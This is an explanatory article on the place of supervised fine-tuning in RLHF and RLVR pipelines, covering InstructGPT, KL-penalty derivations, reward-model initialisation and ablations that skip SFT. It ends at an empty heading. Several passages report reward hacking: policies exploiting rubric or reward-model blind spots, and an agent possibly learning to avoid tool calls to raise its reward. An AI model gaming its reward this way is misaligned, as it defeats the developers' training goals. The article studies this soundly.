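# Supervised fine-tuning before reward modelling and reinforcement learning, and how to test its result

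## The three-stage pipeline and the place of supervised fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect prompts with good responses and train a language model to produce such responses. SFT is usually the first of three stages in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that turned large language models from predictors of text into assistants. In the second stage, developers use people's preferences between responses to train a reward model, which scores responses. In the third, they use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that score higher. Because the later stages build on the weights that SFT produces, developers have to decide when those weights are ready for the next stage.

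The pipeline starts with a base model, a language model trained only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large text corpus. It continues an instruction as it would any other text. The Decoder published an example in which a prompt asked OpenAI's GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a 6-year-old in a few sentences. Instead of an explanation, GPT-3 produced four more requests of the same form, about gravity, relativity, the Big Bang and evolution. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that the model was guessing at a pattern, as if the prompt were text on a random webpage.

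Larger base models behave similarly. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplied the right name but, instead of stopping there, continued with state governors, an executive order and facts about the calendar.

### What enters and leaves each stage

The standard description of the pipeline comes from OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, the instruction-following version of GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how the team hired about 40 contractors as labellers and trained the model in three steps.

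In the first step, the labellers wrote demonstrations, each pairing a prompt with a response for the model to imitate. SFT trains the base model to predict the tokens of each response. The result is a supervised checkpoint, the saved weights used in the later stages. From this point on, researchers call the language model a policy because they treat it as a rule that gives each possible response a probability.

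The second step starts from prompts with several responses each, most of them sampled from supervised models. A labeller ranks between four and nine responses to a prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs with a preferred and a less preferred member. From these pairs the developers train the reward model, a language model whose last layer they have replaced so that it outputs a single number. Its loss is

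$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\,E_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the response that the labeller preferred and $y_l$ the other response. $D$ is the dataset of human comparisons and $E$ an average over it. $K$ is the number of responses ranked for a prompt, and $\binom{K}{2}$ the number of pairs they form. $r_\theta(x,y)$ is the score that the reward model, with weights $\theta$, gives to response $y$. The logistic function $\sigma$ converts the difference between two scores into an estimated probability, between 0 and 1, that a labeller would prefer $y_w$. If the two scores are equal, that probability is 0.5 and the pair contributes a loss of 0.69. If the preferred response scores two points higher, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. The loss depends only on differences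 between scores, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change it. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged zero.

The third step needs only prompts, without any human responses. The developers make two copies of a supervised checkpoint. One is the policy that they go on training, and the other stays frozen as the reference model. The policy writes a response to each prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm named proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes high-scoring responses more probable while limiting the size of each update. PPO maximises

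$$E_{x\sim D_p,\;y\sim\pi_\phi^{\text{RL}}(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r_\theta(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi^{\text{RL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

$D_p$ is the collection of prompts. $\pi_\phi^{\text{RL}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with weights $\phi$, gives response $y$, and $\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the reference model gives it. The expression after the minus sign is the KL penalty, which grows as the policy's probabilities move away from the reference model's. It is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of the log ratio over the policy's own responses. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty and was 0.02 for InstructGPT. At that value, a response that is ten times as probable under the policy as under the reference model has about 0.05 subtracted from its score.

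Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, gave reasons for this penalty. It keeps the policy's responses varied, and it keeps them in the range where the reward model's scores are valid. They also gave the form of the best possible policy under such an objective, which in the present notation is

$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r_\theta(x,y)/\beta}$$

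The optimal policy is thus a reweighted version of the reference model, so a response with zero probability under the reference model still has zero probability under the optimal policy, however high its reward.

| Stage | What enters | InstructGPT's training prompts | What leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Base model and demonstrations | 12,725 (11,295 from labellers, 1,430 from customers) | Supervised checkpoint |
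| Reward modelling | Ranked responses | 33,207 (6,623 from labellers, 26,584 from customers) | Reward model |
| Reinforcement learning | Prompts, with scores from the reward model | 31,144 (all from customers) | Final policy |

Even in this standard example, the procedure was slightly more complicated than the table shows. To compare with InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues trained a supervised model for 16 epochs, or passes through the demonstrations. They started PPO from a different model, trained for two epochs with 10% of the original pretraining data mixed in because they found that this mixture helped PPO. They also added a term for pretraining text to the PPO objective after early runs lost performance on public benchmarks.

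### How supervised fine-tuning came first

Some early experiments did not begin with SFT. Ziegler and colleagues used a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and trained a reward model on labellers' choices of the best of four responses. For summarisation, they ran PPO directly from the pretrained model. For a second task, continuing a story in a given style, they first trained the model on BookCorpus, a collection of books. This prepared it for the kind of text but gave it no demonstrations of the style they wanted.

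The researchers also compared their model with one trained by SFT on human-written summaries followed by PPO. Labellers preferred the model without SFT in 80% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 74% on news articles. This is weaker evidence against SFT than it looks, because the preferred model mostly copied whole sentences from its source, and the researchers suspected that labellers were using copying as a quick check of accuracy. They concluded that the labellers had not judged the kind of quality the model was meant to learn.

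Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) began with SFT in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They fine-tuned GPT-3-style models on a filtered set of 123,169 Reddit posts with summaries by the original posters. The fine-tuned models supplied the first summaries for comparison and the starting weights for the reward model and the policy. The KL penalty now measured distance from this supervised model. People preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a purely supervised model ten times its size. The experiment shows a gain from human feedback on top of SFT, but it had no condition without SFT, so it cannot show how much of that gain depended on SFT.

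OpenAI used the same order of stages for InstructGPT, but extended it from one task to whatever prompts its customers wrote. From lowest to highest, labellers ranked the outputs of GPT-3, GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt, the supervised model, and the PPO models. At the largest size, they preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 in about 85% of comparisons. Supervised fine-tuning at that size took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computation and reinforcement learning took 60, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3.

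Ouyang and colleagues noted that developers can repeat the second and third steps, collecting new comparisons of the latest policy's outputs and training a new reward model on them, though most of their own comparisons came from supervised models.

### What has changed since

In the September 2026 version of his book, Lambert describes current post-training (everything after pretraining) as a sequence of stages built from three methods. SFT teaches format and the basis of instruction-following. Preference tuning, which includes RLHF, adjusts style and qualities that are hard to specify. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) then improves performance on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known results or code with tests.

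The Olmo 3 family from the Allen Institute for AI is an open example. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published the data and intermediate checkpoints as well as the final models. The main models go through SFT, then direct preference optimisation (DPO), then RLVR. DPO uses neither a separate reward model nor PPO. It trains the policy directly on pairs of responses, making the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one than it was under the reference model.

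The preferences need not come from people either. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), 125,000 of the Olmo 3 pairs contain one response from a 32-billion-parameter model and one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, with the larger model's response labelled as better.

The pipeline can also branch from a single SFT checkpoint. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) describes how both Olmo 3 variants first undergo SFT on worked-out reasoning. The reasoning variant, Think, then goes to DPO. The Instruct variant, which answers without a long reasoning trace, undergoes a further round of SFT on instructions before its own DPO, since the reasoning stage had improved its mathematics and code without lengthening its output.

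The reinforcement learning algorithm has changed as well. PPO trains an additional network, the value function, to estimate how much reward to expect. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, report a move to methods without a value function, notably group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each one's reward with the group average. If two of eight answers to a mathematics problem are correct, and a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25. Each correct answer is then 0.75 above the average and each wrong one 0.25 below it, before GRPO rescales these differences by the spread of the group's rewards. If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the comparison. The Olmo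 developers therefore discarded prompts that their model already solved too often.

Some pipelines no longer separate imitation from reinforcement. Jiang and colleagues describe methods that alternate between them, for instance by returning to demonstrations whenever the policy's success rate falls below a threshold. SFT then has no single end point, so developers have to check its result repeatedly during training.

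### Why results do not carry over automatically

The requirements for the checkpoint depend on whether the reward is learned or verifiable. A learned reward is a noisy estimate of human judgement. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and its reward models predicted the preferences of labellers whose data they had not been trained on with 69.6% accuracy. The estimate also becomes less reliable as responses differ more from those in the comparison data. Lambert concludes that RLHF needs a strong starting point, because training can easily over-optimise such a proxy.

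A program that checks a final answer does not become less accurate when the response is in an unfamiliar style, as long as it can find the answer. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) cites this kind of advantage in describing how the language model Mellum 2 was trained. Every prompt in the reinforcement learning data allowed an unambiguous check, so the developers did not need a reward model whose noise could dominate the training signal.

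Verifiable rewards have a weakness too. A reward model scores every response and can give a slightly better failure a slightly higher score, but a checker returns only right or wrong, so the policy must sometimes produce a correct answer before training can begin to favour it. A checkpoint could be adequate for PPO with a reward model and useless for GRPO on hard mathematics, or the reverse. Rubric rewards, where a language model marks each response against criteria written for that prompt, lie in between. *PaperGym* (2026) notes that the policy can learn to exploit blind spots in the marking, so rubric rewards share some of the problems of learned rewards.

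The tasks and the base models differ too. About 57% of InstructGPT's prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, where no program can verify an answer. Its demonstrations were short, with a mean of 38 tokens on labeller-written prompts, while those for Olmo 3 Think contain long reasoning traces. The Olmo developers also deliberately included instruction data and reasoning traces in the later part of base-model training. A 2025 experiment that applies reinforcement learning directly to such a base model therefore still includes some imitation of instruction data, more than the same experiment on GPT-3 would have.

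Ettinger and colleagues also point out that when benchmark problems have leaked into the training data, even spurious rewards can appear to work as well as correct ones. Most open research on RLVR starts from models whose training data only the developer can inspect. Results from mathematics with checked answers are therefore good evidence about that setting, but at most a reason to repeat the test for RLHF with a learned reward model.

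### The decision at the end of supervised fine-tuning

An acceptance test is a check that a supervised checkpoint must pass before reward modelling or reinforcement learning begins. It could use several measurements. Validation loss is the average negative log probability that the model gives to held-out demonstrations. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled responses is correct. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Coverage, which is how much probability the checkpoint gives to the good responses that later training must find, is different from all three.

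The right test also depends on whether the developers wanted SFT to shape behaviour or add knowledge. Shaping behaviour changes which of its available responses a model tends to give, and in what form. Adding knowledge lets a model state and use facts that it could not produce before. OpenAI presented InstructGPT as a case of shaping behaviour. In *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), it described the whole procedure as a way to "unlock" capabilities that GPT-3 already had, and reported using less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. If a team uses SFT to add medical or legal facts, testing manner and format would reveal little about whether it succeeded. In either case, the developers must decide what conditions the supervised checkpoint has to meet before the next stage starts.

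## What later stages take from the supervised checkpoint

The classic RLHF pipeline uses the supervised checkpoint as the starting policy, the reference model for the KL penalty, a source of responses to compare, the starting weights of the reward model, and the baseline for judging later gains. Stiennon and colleagues used their supervised models in all five ways. These uses need different properties. For example, a checkpoint that almost always gives the same decent answer to a given prompt could be a fair baseline but a poor starting policy.

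Developers can also use different models for these purposes. In InstructGPT, three separate fine-tuning runs produced the baseline, the starting point for PPO and the starting point for the reward model. Training with verifiable rewards uses no comparisons or reward model, so the checkpoint serves only as the starting policy, the baseline and, if the developers keep a KL penalty, the reference model.

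### Starting policy for reinforcement learning

PPO and GRPO learn from responses that the policy produces. At the start of training, that policy is the supervised checkpoint, so it needs coverage, meaning that its samples must include good responses often enough for the algorithm to reinforce them.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that OpenAI trained InstructGPT on 256,000 episodes, each consisting of one prompt and one response, over about 31,000 prompts. That is roughly eight responses per prompt. If the checkpoint gives some good kind of response a probability of 0.01, there is about an 8% chance that it appears at least once in eight samples. At a probability of 0.0001, the chance is about 0.08%. The chances can be better in real training, because a policy can learn a way of answering from one prompt and apply it to others. But if a kind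 of response never appears for any prompt, the algorithm can't reinforce it.

The starting policy also has to finish its responses. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt the summarisation experiment of Stiennon and colleagues with openly available Pythia models. Their reward model gives a valid score only at the end-of-text token, so a response without that token has no defined reward. They warn against the common shortcut of also using this token to pad short examples to equal length. The SFT code then ignores the end marker along with the padding, so the model often keeps writing after its summary should have ended.

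A good starting policy can also deteriorate early in PPO. Stiennon and colleagues gave the value function its own network because value updates in a shared network could partially destroy what the policy had learned in pretraining.

### Reference model for the KL penalty

The KL penalty makes the reference model part of the definition of the best policy. For a single prompt $x$, the objective is

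$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

To find its maximum, define a new distribution that multiplies each reference probability by an exponential of the reward:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the new distribution:

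$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Substituting this into the objective cancels the reference probabilities and leaves

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi^*(y\mid x)}$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$, which is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, the form that Ziegler and colleagues gave.

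Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this result as a belief update, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for AI agents that take a sequence of steps. The result holds for both learned and verifiable rewards because the derivation doesn't depend on where $r$ comes from.

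Language models rarely give a response a probability of exactly zero, which no finite reward could raise, but very small probabilities can have almost the same effect. Take an invented example with $\beta=0.5$ and two kinds of response. The better kind has a reward of 2 and a probability of 0.01 under the supervised checkpoint. The ordinary kind has a reward of 0 and a probability of 0.99. The reward multiplies the weight of the better kind by $e^{2/0.5}=e^4\approx54.6$, so its probability under the best policy is

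$$\frac{0.01\times54.6}{0.01\times54.6+0.99}\approx0.36$$

Now suppose that overtraining on the demonstrations had cut the probability of the better kind to 0.0001. With the same rewards and the same penalty, the result is

$$\frac{0.0001\times54.6}{0.0001\times54.6+0.9999}\approx0.005$$

The better response appears in about one sample in three in the first case and about one in 180 in the second, even though optimisation is perfect in both. To raise the second rate to 0.36, the developers would have to widen the reward gap from 2 to about 4.3 or lower $\beta$ to about 0.23. A lower $\beta$ would weaken the penalty everywhere, including on responses that the reward model overrates.

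The penalty also makes some faults of the checkpoint easier to repair than others, because removing a common behaviour requires much less divergence than making a rare one common. If half of the checkpoint's responses show a bad habit, a policy that drops those responses and keeps the rest in proportion has a KL divergence of $\log 2$, or about 0.7. A policy that moves entirely to responses with a total reference probability of 0.0001 has a divergence of about 9.2.

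The penalty's effect depends on $\beta$. At InstructGPT's value of 0.02, a reward gap of 2 would multiply the weight of the better response by $e^{100}$, and the best policy would use that response almost every time from either starting probability. With such a light penalty, a rare response is hard to recover mainly because the policy seldom samples it. The formula describes the result of perfect optimisation, which a training run of limited length may not reach.

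Korbak and colleagues show that without a KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the response or responses with the highest reward, even if the reward represents human preferences perfectly. In OpenAI's tests, labellers gave poor ratings to models trained with a penalty coefficient of 0 or 2, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites a finding that an explicit penalty produced higher reward model scores than stopping training at the same KL distance, but no higher true reward.

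A model other than the supervised checkpoint can serve as the reference. In experiments with a 1.3-billion-parameter policy, Ouyang and colleagues used pretrained GPT-3 as the reference to see whether a stronger penalty could prevent the drops in public benchmark scores. Raising the penalty coefficient to 2, a hundred times its usual value, did not prevent them and sharply lowered the reward. Keeping a policy close to a model therefore does not guarantee that the policy retains that model's abilities.

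### Source of the responses that people compare

Reward models are trained on labellers' comparisons of responses, and for InstructGPT most of those responses came from supervised models. A checkpoint used this way needs to produce varied responses. If its responses to a prompt are nearly identical, labellers will often have no real preference, and their ranking will contain little information. OpenAI excluded pairs that labellers ranked equal from the reward model's training data.

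The responses used to train the reward model should also resemble those that the policy will write during reinforcement learning. This is harder because reinforcement learning is meant to move the policy away from its starting point. A reward model trained only on samples from the supervised checkpoint would have had few examples of the better responses it later has to score. Stiennon and colleagues therefore mixed summaries from the current policy, the initial policy, several baselines and the original human authors. Huang and colleagues counted 47 pairings of sources in the resulting training set. Its responses are up to 169 tokens long, while the human summaries used for SFT have at most 53.

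### Starting weights of the reward model

A reward model has to recognise how responses differ, such as when one contains a factual error or ignores an instruction. The evidence is mixed on whether a model is better at judging responses after being trained to write them, though it seems natural that it would be.

Mostly for historical reasons, OpenAI started its final reward model from a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 that it had fine-tuned on public language datasets. Ouyang and colleagues report, without giving figures, that starting from plain GPT-3 or from the SFT model gave similar results.

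Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, found that SFT had a clear benefit for reward modelling. They used Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI built on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, because its developers had published a checkpoint after each stage of post-training. They trained reward models from these checkpoints on the same small preference dataset, then measured how often each one scored the better response higher in RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 pairs.

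| Starting weights | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B base model | 93.9% | 53.7% | 64.7% | 79.1% | 72.9% |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | 95.3% | 70.8% | 84.9% | 85.8% | 84.2% |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | 94.7% | 69.1% | 82.3% | 80.1% | 81.6% |
| Tülu 3 after RLVR | 93.3% | 65.6% | 83.5% | 78.5% | 80.2% |

The average rose by 11.3 percentage points with SFT, a relative gain of 15.5%, then fell with each later stage. More than four-fifths of the gain came from safety and the harder chat comparisons. Ahrabian and colleagues think post-training had exposed the model to many similar examples.

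The two findings can both be right. OpenAI trained its reward model on a large set of rankings, most of them for prompts from the customers the final model was meant to serve. With that much relevant data, a reward model can learn from the rankings what it did not get from its starting weights. Ahrabian and colleagues trained on little data and tested on pairs from 23 datasets, so knowledge from the SFT stage had more chance to help. They acknowledge that larger training sets might change the result, and their comparison of successive stages covers only one model family.

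A higher benchmark score also does not guarantee a better policy. *RewardBench 2* (2025), which introduces a harder successor to the benchmark, used a range of reward models in PPO. Those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. But results dropped significantly when the reward model and the policy came from different starting points, such as when a reward model built on Llama Instruct trained a policy that started from the Tülu SFT checkpoint. In such cases, some of the highest-scoring reward models failed to improve the policy.

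This is a separate reason to start the reward model from the policy's own supervised checkpoint, or at least a close relative. The match doesn't have to be exact, since OpenAI used one 6-billion-parameter reward model for policies of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, though all were versions of GPT-3. The choice also affects PPO's value function, which both OpenAI and Huang et al. started from the reward model.

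#### The zero point of the reward

After reward-model training, developers also use demonstrations to set the zero point of the reward, shifting scores so that the demonstrations average zero, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Huang and colleagues did this for summarization by computing the mean score of human-written summaries and correcting for it in the reward model's final layer. If a policy's average reward is then above zero, its responses score higher on average than the demonstrations.

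The shift does not change the best policy under the KL-penalised objective, because adding a constant $c$ to every reward multiplies every weight by $e^{c/\beta}$, which $Z(x)$ cancels. The shift matters once developers add a fixed reward of their own. Huang and colleagues assign a reward of −1 to any summary without an end marker. In one of their examples, the supervised model's finished summary scores −3.4, the human author's −1.7 and the PPO model's 2.9. With scores like these, a policy would get a higher reward for leaving the summary unfinished than for finishing it as the supervised model did.

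### Replacing the checkpoint after collecting comparisons

Suppose a team collects comparisons of one checkpoint's responses, trains a reward model on them, and then produces a better supervised checkpoint. The labellers' judgements of the old responses remain valid, but the new checkpoint may write longer answers, use more lists or refuse requests in different words. The reward model has had little training on responses that differ in these ways. The KL penalty also no longer helps as intended, because it keeps the policy near the new checkpoint, while the reward model's scores are most reliable near the old one.

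Reward models can cope with some change in their inputs. Stiennon and colleagues trained theirs on Reddit summaries and tested them on summaries of news articles. The 6.7-billion-parameter version agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, close to the 66.9% agreement between labellers. Similarly, Huang and colleagues' largest reward model reached 68.9% on Reddit posts and 68.6% on news.

Such averages can hide large differences. The Reddit validation set contains 241 pairings of sources, many of which do not occur in the training data. Across batches of these comparisons, the accuracy of Huang and colleagues' smallest reward model ranged from 50.8%, about chance, to 77.1%, and that of their largest ranged from 63.4% to 77.1%. Unfamiliar sources may not explain the whole spread, because some batches may have been harder to judge.

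A change in length is a particular risk. Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to improve summaries with small edits. When the edit made the summary shorter, human evaluators chose the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. If a new checkpoint writes more concisely than the old one, such a reward model could push the policy back towards longer answers.

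A reward model's accuracy can fail completely when the policy moves far enough from the supervised checkpoint. Stiennon and colleagues optimised policies against an early reward model, using different strengths of KL penalty. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but under heavy optimisation the reward model's predictions eventually ran opposite to people's preferences. Huang and colleagues saw the same problem in two runs with their smallest models. The policies earned high rewards, but a GPT judge preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. Some of these summaries ran whole sentences together without spaces.

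A team should expect less severe failures than those from a new checkpoint alone, because PPO pushes the model towards responses that the reward model overrates, whereas SFT doesn't use the reward model. Changing the prompts can also be harmful. *RewardBench 2* reports a significant drop in PPO results when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO. None of these experiments replaced only the supervised checkpoint, so the size of that effect remains uncertain. A team can measure it by asking labellers to compare a sample of the new checkpoint's responses and checking how often the reward model agrees with their choices. If agreement has fallen, the team needs new comparisons.

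With verifiable rewards, this problem largely disappears.

### Baseline for judging later gains

Developers also need the supervised checkpoint as a baseline for measuring what the later stages add. OpenAI measured how often labellers preferred each model's outputs to those of its 175-billion-parameter SFT model, chosen because it performed near the middle of the range. If the baseline were much weaker, labellers would almost always prefer the better models' outputs, and the results would barely distinguish those models.

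A baseline must also be reasonably good at the task, or any later stage will look good by comparison. Stiennon and colleagues checked theirs by applying the same SFT procedure to news articles, where it slightly beat the best published results from mid-2019 on ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with human summaries. They could not afford to collect an equivalent amount of new, high-quality demonstrations, so their experiment does not show whether the labellers could have improved the model as much by writing summaries for SFT.

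Some of the gain over the supervised baseline may come from a change in form. In an experiment by Stiennon and colleagues, differences in length explained about a third of the gap between the supervised and human-feedback models at 6.7 billion parameters. In *Lecture 9* of his RLHF course, Lambert compares Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 models before and after DPO. The SFT answers tend to be a single block of prose, while the DPO answers present the same facts with headings and numbered lists. He also notes that DPO improved Tülu 3's mathematics and coding, so a comparison with the baseline should cover individual skills as well as overall preference.

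The baseline also helps show at which stage scores fell. On DROP, a test of reading comprehension that involves counting and arithmetic, GPT-3 scored 27.5 without examples in the prompt, the SFT model 15.8 and the PPO model without added pretraining text 13.1. On SQuADv2, another reading test, the scores were 64.3, 57.7 and 43.7. Most of the loss on DROP was already there after supervised training, while most of the loss on SQuADv2 appeared only in the PPO model. Without the SFT scores, both declines would have looked like effects of reinforcement learning. This division is approximate, because OpenAI's PPO runs started from a different supervised checkpoint. To divide the losses exactly, developers have to evaluate the checkpoint from which they start reinforcement learning.

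## What happens when the supervised stage is skipped

Without SFT, the base model is the starting policy and usually the reference model too. Some researchers have tried this with a true base model. Others started from a released model that already follows instructions and skipped only a further round of SFT on their own task. The second kind of experiment can show whether the extra round helps, but not whether a model can do without SFT altogether.

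### Preference training from a base model

Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, tested the classic pipeline with and without SFT. In the standard version, they fine-tuned OpenChineseLLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter base model, for two epochs on a million instruction examples. They then ran PPO on 20,000 helpfulness prompts and 8,000 harmlessness prompts, using a reward model trained on annotated pairs of replies. In one run, they skipped the fine-tuning but kept the rest of their PPO recipe. The policy lost much of its ability to produce ordinary language and earned lower rewards than a policy that started from the supervised checkpoint.

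The starting weights of the value function mattered much less than those of the policy. PPO could not teach a base model to hold a conversation, but Zheng and colleagues got similar results whether they started the value function from the reward model, as is usual, or from the SFT model with a new, random output layer. Training the value function on its own before PPO made the early steps more stable.

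The evidence consists of training curves for one model size, with no human ratings of the failed policy. Reward is also a poor guide to quality, since Zheng and colleagues saw other policies receive high rewards for answers that people did not prefer. The run without SFT still counts as a failure, because its policy didn't score well even with the reward model.

The failure probably occurred because the reward model had learned to compare replies from an assistant. A base model may continue a question with more questions, and the reward model has little basis for ranking such continuations. The KL penalty would not help if the base model were also the reference, because it would keep the policy close to a model whose text is unlike those replies.

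PPO from a pretrained model can work, as Ziegler and colleagues' summarisation experiment showed. They trained their reward model on comparisons of the language model's own outputs, so it could score what the policy wrote at the start. The policy learned to copy sentences from the source, which is also a much easier behaviour to find than answering arbitrary requests.

Hugging Face found that DPO depended on SFT too when it developed Zephyr, a chat model released in 2023. It applied DPO to the 7-billion-parameter Mistral base model with and without a supervised stage. Without that stage, the model did far worse on chat benchmarks, and Hugging Face concluded that it had failed to learn from the preferences. The DPO loss may explain part of this, because a base model can reduce it by making the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, even if both remain improbable.

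Anthropic used context distillation instead of a large set of written demonstrations in its 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant. The developers placed a long prompt of example conversations before the user's text, which made a pretrained model respond like an assistant. They then trained the model to give the same token probabilities without the prompt, and used the result as the starting point for reinforcement learning. This is still supervised training, in which the model's own prompted behaviour supplies the targets and the conversations in the prompt serve as demonstrations. The method saves labellers' time, but it can only teach the model to do what it already does when prompted. InstructGPT's labellers ranked prompted GPT-3 above plain GPT-3 but below the SFT model, so a prompt alone gave only part of the benefit of supervised fine-tuning.

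### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and verifiable rewards

The best-known success without SFT is DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported that it had trained this model with GRPO directly from DeepSeek-V3-Base, without demonstrations. Automatic checks rewarded correct final answers and the use of tags to separate reasoning from the answer. The model improved greatly at competition mathematics and learned to write longer reasoning in which it rechecked its own steps. Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026) credit the result with setting off wide interest in this kind of reinforcement learning in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*.

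R1-Zero's responses were often hard to read, and some mixed languages. Neither fault lowered the reward if the answer was correct and the tags were in place. DeepSeek therefore began training DeepSeek-R1 with a small supervised stage, fine-tuning the same base model on thousands of long, readable solutions. It also added a reward for keeping to one language. R1-Zero had shown that reinforcement learning could start without demonstrations, so the supervised stage mainly supplied qualities that the answer checker did not measure.

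The type of reward may explain the difference between R1-Zero and the failed PPO run, since a checker can detect a correct answer even in badly written text. But the two experiments also differed in model size, task, algorithm and the base model's training data. DeepSeek-V3-Base has 671 billion parameters, almost a hundred times as many as the model that Zheng and colleagues used. No one has isolated the effect of the reward by changing it alone.

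The base model's training data further complicates the comparison. Web text contains questions with answers, worked solutions and, increasingly, the output of other language models. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined several base models and found that Qwen2.5 base models could solve mathematics problems well without any chat template, which suggests that their pretraining included question-and-answer text. DeepSeek-V3-Base already produced some of the self-checking that observers had credited to R1-Zero's reinforcement learning.

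When a base model has already trained on examples of good answers, as Olmo 3 had, skipping the SFT stage does not remove all imitation of them. R1-Zero is therefore strong evidence that a capable modern base model can begin reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with checked answers without a separate supervised stage. It is much weaker evidence about a base model like GPT-3, which was pretrained before assistant transcripts were common on the web.

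### Three ablations from 2026

Three experiments from 2026 skipped task-specific SFT. All of them used released models that had already undergone post-training, and their results differed.

#### Tool-calling agents

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, trained agents to avoid tools with more access than a task requires. Each task offered three tools with limited access and three with broader access, and any of the six could complete it. During training, a tool with limited access returned a temporary error on its first use and worked on the second, so the agent had to learn to retry.

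A fixed rule gave the agent a reward of 1 for succeeding with only the limited tools, −1 for using a broader tool before trying all the limited ones, 0.3 for trying every limited tool without completing the task with them, and 0.1 for any other outcome. Long or inefficient responses lowered the reward.

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 1,994 example trajectories before applying GRPO, and the average reward rose steadily to near its maximum. When they started GRPO without the fine-tuning, the reward fell to around zero and stayed there. They suggest that the untuned model rarely produced valid tool calls or coherent sequences of steps, so it trained mostly on failed attempts.

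Their explanation is plausible, but the model may not have been the raw pretrained model that Yang and colleagues call it. Its name, Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, is that of a reasoning model its developers had already post-trained, and it scored 95.8% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, before any further training. The collapse may therefore have come from the details of the task rather than a general inability to follow instructions. For example, responses were limited to 2,048 tokens, and a model that reasons at length might have reached that limit before calling a tool.

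Another possibility is that the policy learned to avoid calling tools. Under the reward rule, a response that calls no tool earns 0.1 before deductions, while a premature call to a broader tool loses a full point. A policy that seldom succeeds can therefore raise its average reward by calling no tools, and an average near zero would fit that behaviour. SFT would prevent this by making successful sequences common enough that using tools earns more on average than not using them.

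#### Business process models

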